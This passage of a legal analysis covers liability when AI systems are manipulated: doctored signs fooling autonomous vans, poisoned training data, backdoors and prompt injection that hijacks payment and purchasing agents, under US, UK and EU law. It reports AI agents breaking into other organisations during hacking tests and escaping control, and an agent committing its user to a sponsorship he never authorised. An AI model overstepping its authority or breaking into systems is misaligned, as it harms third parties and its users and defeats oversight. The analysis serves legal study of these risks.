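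Section 22A has been in force since the 1990s and applies whether a person or an automated system is driving. In their review before the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the Law Commission of England and Wales and its Scottish counterpart proposed a more serious offence for interference that leads an automated vehicle to kill or seriously injure someone. Where no such offence is in force, prosecutors can still use the general law of homicide and assault.

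### Killing through a blameless instrument

Long before computers, criminal law dealt with people who killed through an innocent intermediary. In *R v Michael*, an English case of 1840, a mother gave her baby's nurse a bottle of poison and called it medicine. The nurse left it on a mantelpiece, and a five-year-old boy gave it to the baby, who died. The mother was guilty of murder although she had not planned for the boy to give the poison. Lawyers call the boy an innocent agent because he gave it without knowing of the plan. US federal law has a similar rule for anyone who wilfully causes another person to do something that would be a crime if the instigator did it directly.

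A court can treat a manipulated autonomous van simply as a weapon or a trap, because the van is not a person. The doctrine of innocent agency matters when the manipulator also deceives a human, such as a safety operator who approves a manoeuvre because of a false display. The manipulator remains responsible because the operator did not know what she was approving. A developer's carelessness does not usually relieve the manipulator of responsibility either, although it may make the developer liable as well. In war, separate rules determine whether a killing carried out this way is a crime.

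The manipulator's state of mind is usually harder to establish. If he uncovers a doctored sign when a particular cyclist approaches because he wants her dead, and she dies, he commits murder, even if the trick works only half the time. He does not need to know his victim. Someone who poisons a fleet's camera software in order to kill pedestrians intends to kill whoever the vehicles hit, just as someone who plants a bomb in a station intends to kill whoever happens to be there.

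He may instead want only to embarrass the courier company. English law allows a jury to find that he intended death or serious injury if he knew it was virtually certain. Take the earlier example, in which a van misreads the sign while a cyclist is crossing on 1.8% of trips, and suppose that one such encounter in ten causes a serious injury. The risk is 0.18% per trip. If the trips are independent, the chance of at least one serious injury in 300 trips is

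1 − (1 − 0.0018)³⁰⁰ ≈ 42%

A 0.18% risk is far from virtual certainty, even if he knew all the figures. But taking that risk once for a joke could be enough for recklessness, which in England means that he was aware of a risk and took it unreasonably. Juries do not need a calculation to reach that conclusion. He may be guilty of a serious assault if the cyclist survives, and of manslaughter if she dies. Some American states treat extreme recklessness about human life as murder.

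In 1997 a Florida jury convicted three young people of manslaughter for removing a stop sign from a junction where three teenagers then died in a collision. An appeals court overturned the convictions in 2001 because of the prosecution's closing argument, which limits the case's value as precedent. It still shows that prosecutors can bring such charges without proving that anyone wanted a crash.

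Manslaughter is much harder to prove when the data was poisoned years before the death. Recklessness requires awareness of the risk, and a student who posted nonsense online may never have considered that it could affect self-driving vans. An engineer who poisons a dataset labelled as training material for emergency braking could hardly claim to be unaware of the risk.

If nobody is hurt, the prosecutor may charge an attempt. In England, attempted murder requires an intent to kill, so recklessness isn't enough. The American hacking statute also punishes attempts, so Calo and colleagues ask whether someone who defaces a sign attempts to attack every car that passes, including those with human drivers.

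### Researchers and people who hide their faces

Researchers find these weaknesses with the same methods that attackers use to exploit them. The American statute has no exception for research, although US copyright law has one for good-faith encryption research. Calo and colleagues feared that a broad reading of the statute would discourage outside testing of AI systems, partly because companies might sue to avoid embarrassment. They also feared that if a court ruled against someone for using a dangerous sign, prosecutors would use the ruling to pursue people who only wanted to avoid face recognition.

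*Van Buren* partly resolves this concern. Before the decision, American appeals courts disagreed about whether using a system for an improper purpose broke the access rule. Researchers designing a transfer attack commonly start by sending a commercial model many questions and using its answers to build a copy. Siva Kumar and colleagues showed that this might have been a crime where courts read the rule broadly and the terms of service banned reverse engineering. They correctly predicted that the Supreme Court would read the rule narrowly, and argued that this would improve security in the long term. The American Constitution Society's article also finds that researchers have less to worry about since the decision, despite the uncertainty about terms of service.

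In 2022 the US Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. This protects researchers only as long as the policy lasts, and it does not stop companies from suing. The UK's Computer Misuse Act, as Parliament passed it, contained no defence for research. Many researchers therefore choose methods that avoid the legal risk. Wang and colleagues used borrowed and rented cars, and Graf and colleagues used stored copies of web pages. Neither method lets researchers test a live system whose owner refuses permission, though the public may most need to know about the faults in such a system.

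Calo and colleagues want legislators to clarify the Act and exempt research into AI's resistance to manipulation. Prosecutors have less need of a broad hacking law where older offences already apply. The shoplifter is guilty of theft whether or not her make-up fooled the cameras, and the man with the stickers endangered traffic. A traveller who only paints her face has harmed nobody. Relying on older offences would leave some gaps, mainly where someone ruins a valuable model without causing physical danger, committing fraud or breaking in. The victim might then have to sue for compensation.

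## Civil liability of makers for a system that could be deceived

The cyclist hit by the courier company's van can sue the man who put the stickers on the stop sign, but the police may never find him, and if they do, he may have no money. Her lawyer will probably look instead at the carmaker and the smaller firm that supplied the camera software. Neither company touched the sign, so the lawyer would have to argue that their products were too easy to deceive.

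That argument has three premises:

1. The maker could have foreseen this kind of manipulation.
2. The maker could have made the system safer at a reasonable cost.
3. The weakness contributed to the harm.

The closest court cases concern hacked and stolen cars, not doctored signs, but the carmakers raised most of the objections the van's maker would raise.

Under American law, the cyclist has two main kinds of claim, negligence and design defect. For negligence, she has to show that the maker owed her a duty of care and injured her by failing to take reasonable care. A design-defect claim concerns the product more than the maker's conduct. Many states ask whether the design's foreseeable risks outweigh its benefits, and usually expect the plaintiff to point to a safer design. Some ask whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect.

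### What a maker should foresee

According to the lawsuits against them, Kia and Hyundai made millions of cars between 2011 and 2021 that an unskilled thief could steal in under 90 seconds. The cars lacked an immobiliser, a device that stops the engine from starting without the right key, and a thief could turn the ignition switch with pliers or a USB cord. In two Ohio cases, teenagers stole such cars and crashed them, killing Matthew Moshi and badly injuring Donald Strench. A lower court dismissed the claims against the carmakers. In *Moshi et al. v. Kia Motors Am., Inc., et al* (2025), the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Ohio and three other states, revived the design-defect claims by two votes to one.

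The lower court had relied on Ohio decisions about drivers who leave their keys in the car. In 1964 the Ohio Supreme Court held that such a driver could not reasonably anticipate the theft, let alone the thief's accident. In 1985 it refused to let a plaintiff rely on statistics about how often stolen cars crash, because doing so would make every forgetful owner liable.

The Sixth Circuit held that these decisions do not protect carmakers. Ohio law judges foreseeability from the defendant's position, and a manufacturer must be an expert on its own product. Plaintiffs can therefore use research literature, industry knowledge and statistics to show what the manufacturer should have known. The most important evidence was a federal anti-theft standard. When regulators adopted it in 1968, they cited an 18.2% accident rate among stolen cars.

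By the same reasoning, the cyclist could rely on the published experiments with altered road signs and on the US government's catalogue of such attacks. The carmaker could answer that such attacks mostly failed when researchers tried them on commercial cars. That answer is much weaker if the company never tested its own van, because an expert on the product would be expected to know whether the van could resist them.

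A maker's liability also depends on when it could have known of the danger. In 2022 a video on how to steal the cars set off the "Kia Challenge", in which teenagers stole them for joyrides. The court did not count the craze against the original design, because it began years after the companies had built the cars. But the court did not excuse the companies either, since they did not have to foresee exactly how the accidents would happen. Similarly, the van's maker could be liable without having foreseen these particular stickers. If researchers first discovered this kind of attack after the van left the factory, the discovery would not make the original design careless, though many states might then require the maker to warn owners.

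### A safer design, when no design is immune

The second premise requires only a safer design, not a perfect one. That would answer the carmaker if it argued that being deceivable cannot be a defect because no known defence stops every manipulation. An immobiliser cannot stop a thief with a tow truck, but according to the Ohio complaints, 96% of other manufacturers' cars had one by 2015, compared with 26% of Kias and Hyundais, and the device cost about $170 per vehicle.

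Judge Learned Hand gave a well-known test for such cases in 1947. A party is careless if the burden of a precaution, *B*, is less than the probability of the harm, *P*, multiplied by the size of the loss, *L*. Suppose one van in 10,000 would injure somebody during its life because of a doctored sign, and an average injury costs $500,000. Checking the camera's reading against a stored map would prevent 80% of these injuries. The check is then worth

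0.8 × (1 / 10,000) × $500,000 = $40 per van

On these figures, the maker should add the check if it costs $30 but not if it costs $170. The maker can also count any accidents that the precaution would cause. An outdated map, for example, might make the van brake hard where there is no longer a stop sign.

Nobody knows *P*, and a past with few incidents is poor evidence of it. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Kia, Hyundai face $1 billion in lawsuits over easy-to-steal cars* (2026), Kia dropped immobilisers from many American models in 2011, but thieves did not notice until about 2020. The anthropologist Jeffrey Brantingham told the newspaper that thefts in Atlanta "exploded" as soon as the story broke in June 2022. He expects thefts of these cars in Los Angeles to remain elevated until 2042. A company that had estimated the risk from its first nine years of sales would have badly underestimated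 it. A sticker pattern that deceives a popular van could spread just as fast, because anyone with a printer could copy it.

Even if no better model exists, the plaintiff can criticise how the maker used the one it had. The developer of an invoice agent can't buy a language model that never follows a stranger's instructions, but it can prevent the agent from changing a supplier's bank details without verification. A court could treat that limit as the safer design. A warning might be enough for the company that buys the agent, but a warning in the van's manual does little for a cyclist, who won't see it.

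### When a stranger's crime breaks the chain

A superseding cause is a later act, often a crime, that frees an earlier careless party from liability. The carmaker would say that the man's use of the stickers was clearly such an act. American courts often answer this argument with a rule from the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of the law by the American Law Institute. Under § 449, a third person's act, even a crime, does not free the defendant from liability if the likelihood of that act is one of the hazards that make the defendant careless. For example, a burglar's crime does not free a locksmith who installed a lock that any key will open.

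The Sixth Circuit applied this rule to the stolen cars and noted that Ohio courts had done much the same before. They had accepted, for example, that a lift manufacturer may be liable for an injury even though a vandal tampered with the lift. The lift case is closer to the doctored sign than the car thefts are.

In some ways the cyclist's claim is stronger than Moshi's. A thief had to steal the Kia and then drive it badly, whereas the van drove into the junction because of its own error. But the joyriders were merely careless, while the manipulator may have wanted to hurt someone, and courts are generally more willing to let deliberate harm break the chain of causation. The maker's defence would be strongest if a man uncovered the sign only when a particular enemy was cycling past, because this looks more like an unusual murder than an ordinary hazard of driverless vans.

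The third premise requires comparing what happened with what the safer design would have done. An immobiliser would very probably have stopped the teenagers from starting the cars. The map check would have stopped the van only if the map showed that sign, and the carmaker could argue that a manipulator who knew about the check would have chosen a temporary sign at roadworks. Rerunning any saved camera images with the check added could show whether the van would have stopped.

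Proving causation doesn't guarantee full compensation. Since 2003, as the Sixth Circuit noted, Ohio has allowed damages for personal injury to be divided according to fault, so a jury could assign most of the blame to the manipulator.

### Cars that could be hacked and cars that were stolen

In 2015 two researchers took control of a moving Jeep over the internet, and Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles to fix the flaw. Owners sued, arguing that they had overpaid for a car that hackers could control. A federal court dismissed the case in 2020, and an appeals court agreed in 2022, because the owners had not produced evidence of a financial injury. A similar lawsuit against Toyota and other carmakers had already failed, since nobody had hacked the plaintiffs' cars and the risk seemed speculative. An owner who learns from a research paper that stickers can deceive her car would probably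 face the same problem, unlike a cyclist injured by such a car.

Thieves had actually stolen thousands of Kias and Hyundais, which gave those plaintiffs a much stronger position. The companies settled with car owners for $145 million. Clough (2026), in *9th Circ. Upholds Hyundai, Kia Theft Defect Settlement*, reports that an appeals court approved the deal in January 2026 despite the objection that it shortchanged owners whose cars had never been stolen. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Settlement with Hyundai and Kia* (2025) announced a separate agreement between the companies and 36 attorneys general that includes free anti-theft updates. The Los Angeles Times puts the agreement's value at $9 million.

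Insurers that paid for thefts of Kia and Hyundai cars want to recover more than $1 billion. In September 2026 the Ninth Circuit allowed them to pursue claims against the carmakers' South Korean parent companies in California. Santiago (2026) explains in *Appeals court reinstates insurer theft claims against Kia, Hyundai parents* that the decision was about jurisdiction and did not settle whether the cars were defective.

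*Moshi* did not finally settle that question either, because the judges had to assume that the plaintiffs' allegations were true and decided only that the claims could continue. *Automakers Potentially Liable for Stolen Cars*, an article from the American law firm Stites & Harbison, calls this the first time that carmakers have faced potential liability for damage caused by joyriding thieves. The decision interprets Ohio's product liability statute, and other states may disagree.

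Several cities also sued over what the thefts cost them. In the Ninth Circuit's *City of Buffalo v. Hyundai Motor America, Inc* (2025), the carmakers argued that they had no special relationship with the cities that would oblige them to prevent other people's crimes. The court held that Wisconsin and Ohio law did not require one, because the cities alleged that the companies themselves were careless in designing and selling cars, and a company owes ordinary care in its own activities.

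Judge Bade dissented because she thought federal law blocked the claims. The federal anti-theft standard deliberately lets carmakers choose how to prevent theft, and a state court that required immobilisers would take that choice away. If federal regulators set a similarly flexible standard for resisting doctored signs, the van's maker could use the same argument against a claim that it should have installed a map check.

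The Ninth Circuit was less sure about New York law, so it asked the New York Court of Appeals, the state's highest court, whether the carmakers owed the state's cities a duty of care. The court accepted the question in *City of Buffalo v Hyundai Motor Am., Inc* (2025). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business lobby, urged the court not to create a duty to prevent other people's crimes merely because they are foreseeable. Shapiro, Burrus and Ketcham (2026) also supported the carmakers in *Amicus Brief*, arguing that thieves had caused the harm and that the cars met federal rules. According to the Chamber, the parties settled in April 2026, apparently before the court answered.

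The same court has since taken a narrow view of foreseeability in another case. WXXI News' *Appeals court upholds dismissal of social media claims* (2026) reports that in November the court rejected claims against social media companies over a racist mass shooting in Buffalo. The majority did not accept that the shooting was a natural and foreseeable consequence of the platforms' design. The cyclist could answer that the gunman chose to kill, whereas the van only followed its software.

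### The European Union's new product rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for defective products even if they were not careless. It covers products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026 (the EU corrected the date from 9 December). A van sold in November 2026 stays under the 1985 rules, even if it crashes in 2030.

Article 4(1) of the directive expressly counts software as a product. DataGuidance's *EU* points out that the directive's introductory notes treat the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer. Article 2(2) exempts free and open-source software that its authors supply outside any business, but a carmaker that builds such software into its van is still liable for the van under Article 8(1).

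Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider how people will foreseeably use it, whether it continues to learn after sale, and any relevant safety rules, including those on cybersecurity. The cyclist does not have to prove that a safer design existed, although evidence of one would help her. She would argue that people are entitled to expect a driverless van to stop at a sign that any human driver can read. The carmaker could answer that nobody can expect a camera to resist every pattern, and that under Article 7(3) a product is not defective merely because a better one exists.

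The directive also gives makers a reason to keep their systems up to date. A maker can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the sale (Article 11(1)(c)). Article 11(2) removes this defence if the defect comes from software, or from a missing safety update, that is within the maker's control. Under Article 4(5), a maker that is able to supply updates has such control. If the van's maker learns in 2028 that a pattern deceives its vans, and could send a fix, it cannot defend itself by showing that the van was safe when it left the factory in 2027.

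Under Article 13(1), once the cyclist has proved that a defect caused her injury, the carmaker cannot reduce her compensation because a stranger's crime also helped to cause it. If the carmaker and the software firm are both liable, Article 12(1) allows her to claim the whole sum from either. The software firm may escape liability under Article 11(1)(f) if the defect lay in the design of the van, for instance because the carmaker chose to rely on a single camera.

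The cyclist still has to prove the defect, her injury and the link between them. Once she has presented a plausible claim, Article 9 requires the maker to disclose relevant evidence, though the court can protect trade secrets. This could give her experts the maker's test results and training records. Article 10 provides several presumptions, which the maker can try to rebut.

| Provision | What the cyclist shows | What the court presumes |
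|---|---|---|
| Article 10(2)(a) | The maker failed to disclose relevant evidence | The van was defective |
| Article 10(2)(b) | The van broke a mandatory safety rule that protects against this kind of harm | The van was defective |
| Article 10(2)(c) | An obvious malfunction in foreseeable use or ordinary circumstances caused the harm | The van was defective |
| Article 10(3) | The van was defective, and the harm is typical of that defect | The defect caused the harm |
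| Article 10(4) | Proof is excessively difficult, and a defect or a causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

The maker could argue that the van worked normally and the fault was in the sign, even though driving straight past a stop sign looks like an obvious malfunction. The cyclist might do better with Article 10(4), which mentions technical complexity. The penalty for failing to disclose evidence may not help her if the van has overwritten its camera images, because the maker has to disclose only the evidence it has at its disposal.

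A maker also has a state-of-knowledge defence under Article 11(1)(e). It is not liable if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available when it sold the product or while it still controlled it. In 1997, the EU's Court of Justice held that the older version of this defence depends on the most advanced knowledge that was accessible, not on what the company or its industry knew. Researchers have published attacks on road-sign software for years, so the defence would probably fail for an ordinary altered sign. It is more likely to succeed for a well-hidden backdoor in a model that the maker bought, if no method available at the time could have detected it. Article 18 allows member states to remove the defence in some circumstances, so the result may depend on the country.

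A backdoor could also stay dormant until after the victim's right to compensation has expired. Under Article 17, that right normally ends ten years after the product reached the market. Someone injured by a van in its eleventh year could not claim under the directive, even if the backdoor had been there from the start.

### A payment agent that loses only money

Suppose a stranger's email makes a company's invoice agent send $20,000 to a thief. The company has no claim under the directive, because Article 5 compensates only natural persons. A pensioner whose personal agent made the same mistake would have no claim either. Article 6 covers death, injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data not used for work. It covers other financial losses only when they result from one of these.

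If the same email also made the pensioner's agent delete her family photographs, she could claim the cost of restoring them, perhaps fifty dollars, but not the money that went to the thief, which might be her savings.

Both victims would have to rely on other law, which Article 6(3) leaves in place. They might have a contract with the developer, but software contracts often limit the seller's liability, and Article 15 of the directive forbids such limits only for claims under the directive. Outside contracts, German law seldom compensates for financial loss caused by mere carelessness, while French law does so more readily. Most American states also bar buyers from recovering purely financial losses under product liability law. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make fault-based claims over AI easier to prove, but withdrew the proposal in 2025.

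### Article 15 of the AI Act

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act addresses data corruption more directly. It requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to resist outsiders who try to change their behaviour by exploiting weaknesses. Where appropriate, developers must take measures against poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components and inputs designed to cause mistakes. Because the Act treats these as cybersecurity problems, a claimant can argue that they also count as cybersecurity problems under the product directive's test.

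The EU has postponed these duties, along with the Act's logging duty, until 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by certain other EU safety laws.

Article 15 will not cover many of the systems described in earlier sections. The lender whose model learned that skateboarders are risk-averse would have to comply, because credit scoring is on the Act's list of high-risk uses, but the article probably would not apply to the invoice agent. The Act excludes systems built only for military use, and it leaves cars to the EU's separate vehicle rules, which are supposed to take its requirements into account. Those rules already require carmakers to manage cybersecurity risks, and their list of threats includes forged satellite-navigation messages.

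Even when Article 15 applies, the word "appropriate" is vague. European standards bodies are writing technical standards to define it more precisely. A developer that follows an officially recognised standard will be presumed to comply with the corresponding parts of the Act.

### How courts use rules and standards

A mandatory duty can affect a civil claim even if the law imposing it doesn't mention compensation. In the EU, breaching such a duty can trigger the presumption in Article 10(2)(b) that the product is defective. In many American states, breaking a safety law meant to prevent the kind of accident that occurred counts as negligence in itself.

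Complying with the rules helps a maker's case less than breaking them harms it. American courts usually treat compliance as evidence of care, but a jury can decide that the legal minimum was not enough. Under the product directive, compliance excuses a maker only if the legal requirements themselves caused the defect (Article 11(1)(d)). If none of the compulsory tests included a doctored sign, a carmaker could not use this defence just because its van had passed them all.

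Voluntary standards and official guidance can show what a competent maker should have known. They can also help a maker that followed them, particularly if it kept records of its tests. The Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, already acts against companies with poor computer security. Calo and colleagues suggest that it also treat weak resistance to known manipulation techniques as an unfair practice, though they admit that someone would have to decide what makes a system "too easy" to trick.

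Industry custom is weaker evidence than a formal standard. In 1928 two tugboats lost their barges in a storm off the American coast. Radio receivers would have brought them weather warnings, but few tugs carried any. Judge Learned Hand still held the tugs' owner liable in 1932, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a cheap and useful precaution. The van's maker might tell the court that most carmakers also appear to rely on the camera alone to read road signs. The cyclist's lawyer could reply that following industry custom did not protect the tugs' owner from liability.

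## Civil liability of operators, and who pays when the manipulator is not found

The tugs' owner was liable because it sent the tugs to sea without radios, regardless of who built them. The cyclist could likewise sue the courier company, which put the van on the road but did not build it. In traffic and insurance law, such a company is often called the operator. The cyclist could argue that the company was careless, or that it was liable for whatever the van did on its behalf, even if the company had been careful.

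### Carelessness in permissions, supervision and updates

A courier company decides which routes its vans take, when to install updates and when to take a van off the road, although it can't retrain a camera model. Its legal position is weakest if it kept using a route after two vans misread the same sign there the week before. If no van anywhere had ever misread a sign, the cyclist would struggle to say what the company should have done differently.

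A company that uses a software agent makes more of the relevant choices itself. Frankfurt Kurnit, an American law firm, expects courts to ask whether the company took reasonable care in choosing a vendor, testing the agent, monitoring its output and responding to incidents. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) mentions "negligent hiring", the liability of someone who takes on an agent without proper checks. Buyers can now check published test results. In the *INFUSE* benchmark, attacks compromised one cheap model about five times as often as another, and a company that gave the weaker model access to its bank account would have to justify that choice.

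Industry guidance can help a court decide what a careful deployer does. The Frontier Model Forum lists measures such as isolating the agent, granting only the permissions it needs, watching for unusual behaviour and keeping logs. It considers granting each permission only while a task requires it to be an open research problem, so a company that didn't do this was probably not careless. The guidance is not binding, and the AI companies behind it have an interest in deployers taking precautions. Frankfurt Kurnit expects the standard of care to rise as practice matures, so running a fairly autonomous agent with little oversight may seem reasonable now but negligent later.

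Judge Hand's formula also applies to deployers. In the earlier example of emails announcing a supplier's new bank account, acting on an unchecked email cost $200 on average. If a phone call to the supplier costs $10 in wages and exposes nearly every fraud, a company that doesn't call is careless by this test.

In that example the company loses its own money, so it is the victim as well as the deployer. If it was careless, it may recover less from the agent's developer. Frankfurt Kurnit expects vendors to make human approval a condition of sale, and a company that switched off the approval step might lose its claim under such a contract. But the contract binds only the companies that signed it, so it can't take away a claim by the cyclist or another outsider.

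### Whether a hijacked agent still acts for its user

Agency law decides when one person's acts count as another's. An agent must agree to act on a principal's behalf and under its control. Software can't agree, so it doesn't fit the definition. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) discusses a government department's software agent and still expects courts to treat it as the deployer's instrument, because the deployer configured it, gave it credentials and presented it to the public as acting for the department. The paper considers the scope of the software's authority the harder question.

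*AI Agents and the Law* (2025) explains that a human agent has the authority the principal gives in words, plus whatever the agent "reasonably understands" the task to require. A human agent who overspends by $50 may have to repay it. Software has no money, so either the deployer or the seller bears the loss.

*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) describes a case reported by the *New York Times*. A man asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000, for a corporate sponsorship. He said he couldn't pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend. In Yao's view, the man had authorised the agent to approach organisers but not to agree to a sponsorship, and Yao would ask whether the agent had ever asked him about the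 sponsorship.

Nobody hijacked the Davos agent. If a stranger had planted the idea of a sponsorship in an email, the case for actual authority would be even weaker, because the instruction would not have come from the user. Yet Cornell Policy Review's *Ignore Prior Instructions* points out that a hijacked agent holds the proper credentials and operates within its permitted scope. The permissions a system administrator sets are different from the authority a court recognises, but an outsider usually sees only the permissions.

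For this reason the deployer may still be bound by a contract. Suppose an email with injected instructions makes a company's purchasing agent order 500 laptops from an honest seller. The company has used the agent for a year and paid for all its orders. The seller can argue apparent authority, meaning that the company's own conduct led the seller to reasonably believe the agent could place the order. The manipulator could not use this argument, because he knew the truth. *Rogue AI Agents Won’t Be Testifying—You Will* (2026), from Venable, another American law firm, describes a second route, ratification. If the company learns what happened and keeps the laptops anyway, the law treats the order as authorised from the start.

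Harm to a stranger raises a different problem, because the stranger never relied on the agent's authority. An employer must normally pay for wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work, even if it chose and trained them well. In *Who should be responsible for OpenAI’s hack of Hugging Face?*, Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, argues that this rule does not currently cover AI agents, because they are neither employees nor legal persons with duties of their own. If the law extended it to them, Weil would apply the usual limits. Under those limits, a nightclub is liable for a bouncer who handles a customer too roughly, but not for one who leaves his post to assault a romantic rival.

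A hijacked agent differs from both bouncers because it is pursuing a stranger's purpose. Yao proposes reading the agent's log step by step to find where it departed from the task its user had authorised. For injections, it would help to ask whether the manipulator gave the agent false facts or a new task. An invoice agent that pays a thief because of a forged account number is still doing its task, like a bookkeeper deceived by a forged letter, but one that deletes a customer's files, following instructions in an email, has abandoned it.

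Under that test alone, deployers would be least likely to be held liable in the most extreme hijackings. But the customer would still have a strong negligence claim, because the company would have to explain why an agent that pays invoices could delete customers' files.

The agent's vendor may also be liable. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court in California allowed discrimination claims to proceed against a company that sells software for screening job applicants, on the theory that the company acted as a legal agent of the employers it served. The defendant was the company, so the court did not have to decide whether a program can be a legal agent.

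### What AB 316 bars and what it leaves

Under AB 316, a California law in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not assert "that the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm" (FindLaw, *California Code, Civil Code*). The word "used" extends this rule to deployers and ordinary users as well as developers.

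The California Senate Rules Committee's *AB 316* (2025), an analysis for legislators, acknowledges that no defendant had yet succeeded with this defence. Its example is a Canadian case in which Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay him $812.02. Mondaq's *California eliminates the autonomous AI defense* calls the new prohibition on the defence "narrow but targeted".

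The law still lets a defendant raise any other defence, present evidence about causation and foreseeability, and show the "comparative fault of any other person or entity". The California Chamber of Commerce and the trade group TechNet had feared that courts might read the bill as excluding all evidence about how an AI system behaved. Amendments in September 2025 clarified which defences and evidence defendants could still use.

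A deployer in California may argue that a stranger caused the harm by hijacking its agent and deserves most of the blame. It may also argue that nobody could have foreseen the trick, or that the loss would have happened without the agent. But it can't escape liability by arguing that the agent acted on its own when it followed the instructions in the manipulator's email. A jury could assign a share of the fault to the manipulator, even if he is never identified, but not to the agent, because the agent is not a "person or entity".

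The deployer will still need evidence that the stranger exists. If its log contains the injected email, it can show the court what the stranger did. Without a log, the claim that somebody must have hijacked the agent could sound much like the defence that AB 316 bars. The law therefore gives deployers a reason to keep records that investigators often find missing.

AB 316 does not make anyone liable by itself. The plaintiff still has to prove carelessness, a defect or some other legal wrong. Yao notes that the law rejects autonomy as a complete excuse but does not specify how to divide responsibility among the user, the developer and the system's design.

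### Breaches that no outsider caused

OpenAI had no manipulator to blame when its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The agents were taking a test of their hacking skills and, according to Weil, broke in to get the answers. That same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three other organisations, also during testing.

In The Straits Times' *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*, Ryan Calo, who co-wrote *Is Tricking a Robot Hacking?*, doubted that a criminal case against OpenAI would succeed, because the company would have to have been at least reckless. He thought that OpenAI could point to the lack of precedent in a civil case but that later defendants could not, because proving that somebody could have anticipated such an incident "shouldn't be so hard now that it's begun to happen". Matthew Tokson of the University of Utah said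 that lawyers disagree about when companies should be liable. Some want companies to pay whenever an agent escapes and causes damage, while others would first ask whether the company was negligent or the accident was unforeseeable.

Weil belongs to the first group. He thinks negligence would be hard to prove even in this case, because relaxing a model's safeguards for a test may have been reasonable given what OpenAI knew and the benefits of testing. He would treat developing the most advanced AI like keeping wild animals, where the keeper pays for any harm they cause, however careful he was.

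California takes a harsher view of what OpenAI knew. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026), filed in November, calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, it alleges, OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous without proper oversight and in a flawed environment. It also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped, and that the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. These are allegations, and because the state is suing for unfair competition and public nuisance, the court may never decide what ordinary negligence law requires.

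According to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), OpenAI replied that the state seemed to be picking on one company over a problem that all the major AI labs have found. That may be a fair complaint about who gets sued, but it hardly helps OpenAI argue that the danger was unforeseeable. Florida's attorney general and a non-profit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, have also sued OpenAI. According to the National Law Review's *OpenAI Sued for AI Agent Hacks* (2026), the non-profit argues that AI developers can't avoid the consequences of unsafe actions by claiming that "an AI did it".

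Even before July 2026, a deployer could hardly call hijacking unforeseeable, because researchers, governments and AI companies had been warning about prompt injection for years. The breaches add little on that point, but they make it harder to defend giving an agent more access than its job requires, since a company now has to expect an agent to misuse that access even if no stranger interferes.

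Yao discusses the argument that courts should ask whether a general type of failure was foreseeable, even if nobody could have predicted the particular mistake. Yao accepts that this helps to show that a company had a duty of care, but not that it helps to divide the blame. If a stranger hijacked a deployer's agent, the deployer can ask the court to put much of the blame on the stranger, but OpenAI has no such stranger to blame.

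### An insurer that pays first

In Britain, the cyclist would avoid most of these arguments. Under section 2 of the *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018*, if an insured automated vehicle causes an accident on a public road while driving itself, its insurer must compensate the victim. She does not have to prove that the van was defective or that anyone was careless. The van need only have partly caused the accident, so the insurer can't refuse to pay because someone had doctored the sign. If she was partly to blame, her compensation falls accordingly.

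The Act covers death, injury and most damage to other people's property, but not the van itself or goods it carries for payment. It applies only to vehicles on an official list. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for a system of authorisation to replace that list.

The 2018 Act has no clause on hacking by an outsider. Under section 2(6), insurers may limit this liability only as section 4 allows, and section 4 covers only two situations. The first is a prohibited software change made by an insured person or with their knowledge, and the second is a failure to install an update that the insured person knew, or should have known, was safety-critical. The first does not cover a sticker, which changes no software, or a hacker who secretly rewrote the van's program, because the courier company would not have known about the change.

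Even in those two situations, the insurer can refuse payment only to an insured person. It still has to pay the cyclist, and can then reclaim the money from the insured person at fault, as far as the policy allows. A courier company that ignored a critical update that protected against doctored signs might therefore have to pay for her broken leg.

A complete takeover may fall outside the scheme. The Act defines a vehicle as driving itself if it is "not being controlled" by an individual and does not need to be monitored by one. A hacker who steers a van from his laptop is an individual controlling it, so an insurer could argue that section 2 does not apply. The victim could answer that the definition refers to the van's mode, and that the van was in self-driving mode throughout. The man with the stickers never controls the van in this sense, so his victim has a clearer claim.

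After paying, the insurer can use section 5 to claim from anyone else who was liable to the victim, such as the carmaker or the manipulator. Hogan Lovells' *The road ahead* warns that insurers must pay the whole claim and may then face long legal battles to recover other parties' shares. The dispute over whether the carmaker should have installed a map check still takes place, but the cyclist no longer has to wait for the result. The insurer has two years from the settlement to bring its claim, according to Keoghs' *Driverless Vehicles and Product Liability*. If the police identify the manipulator in the third year, the insurer will normally be too late to sue him under this section.

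### Losses that insurers exclude

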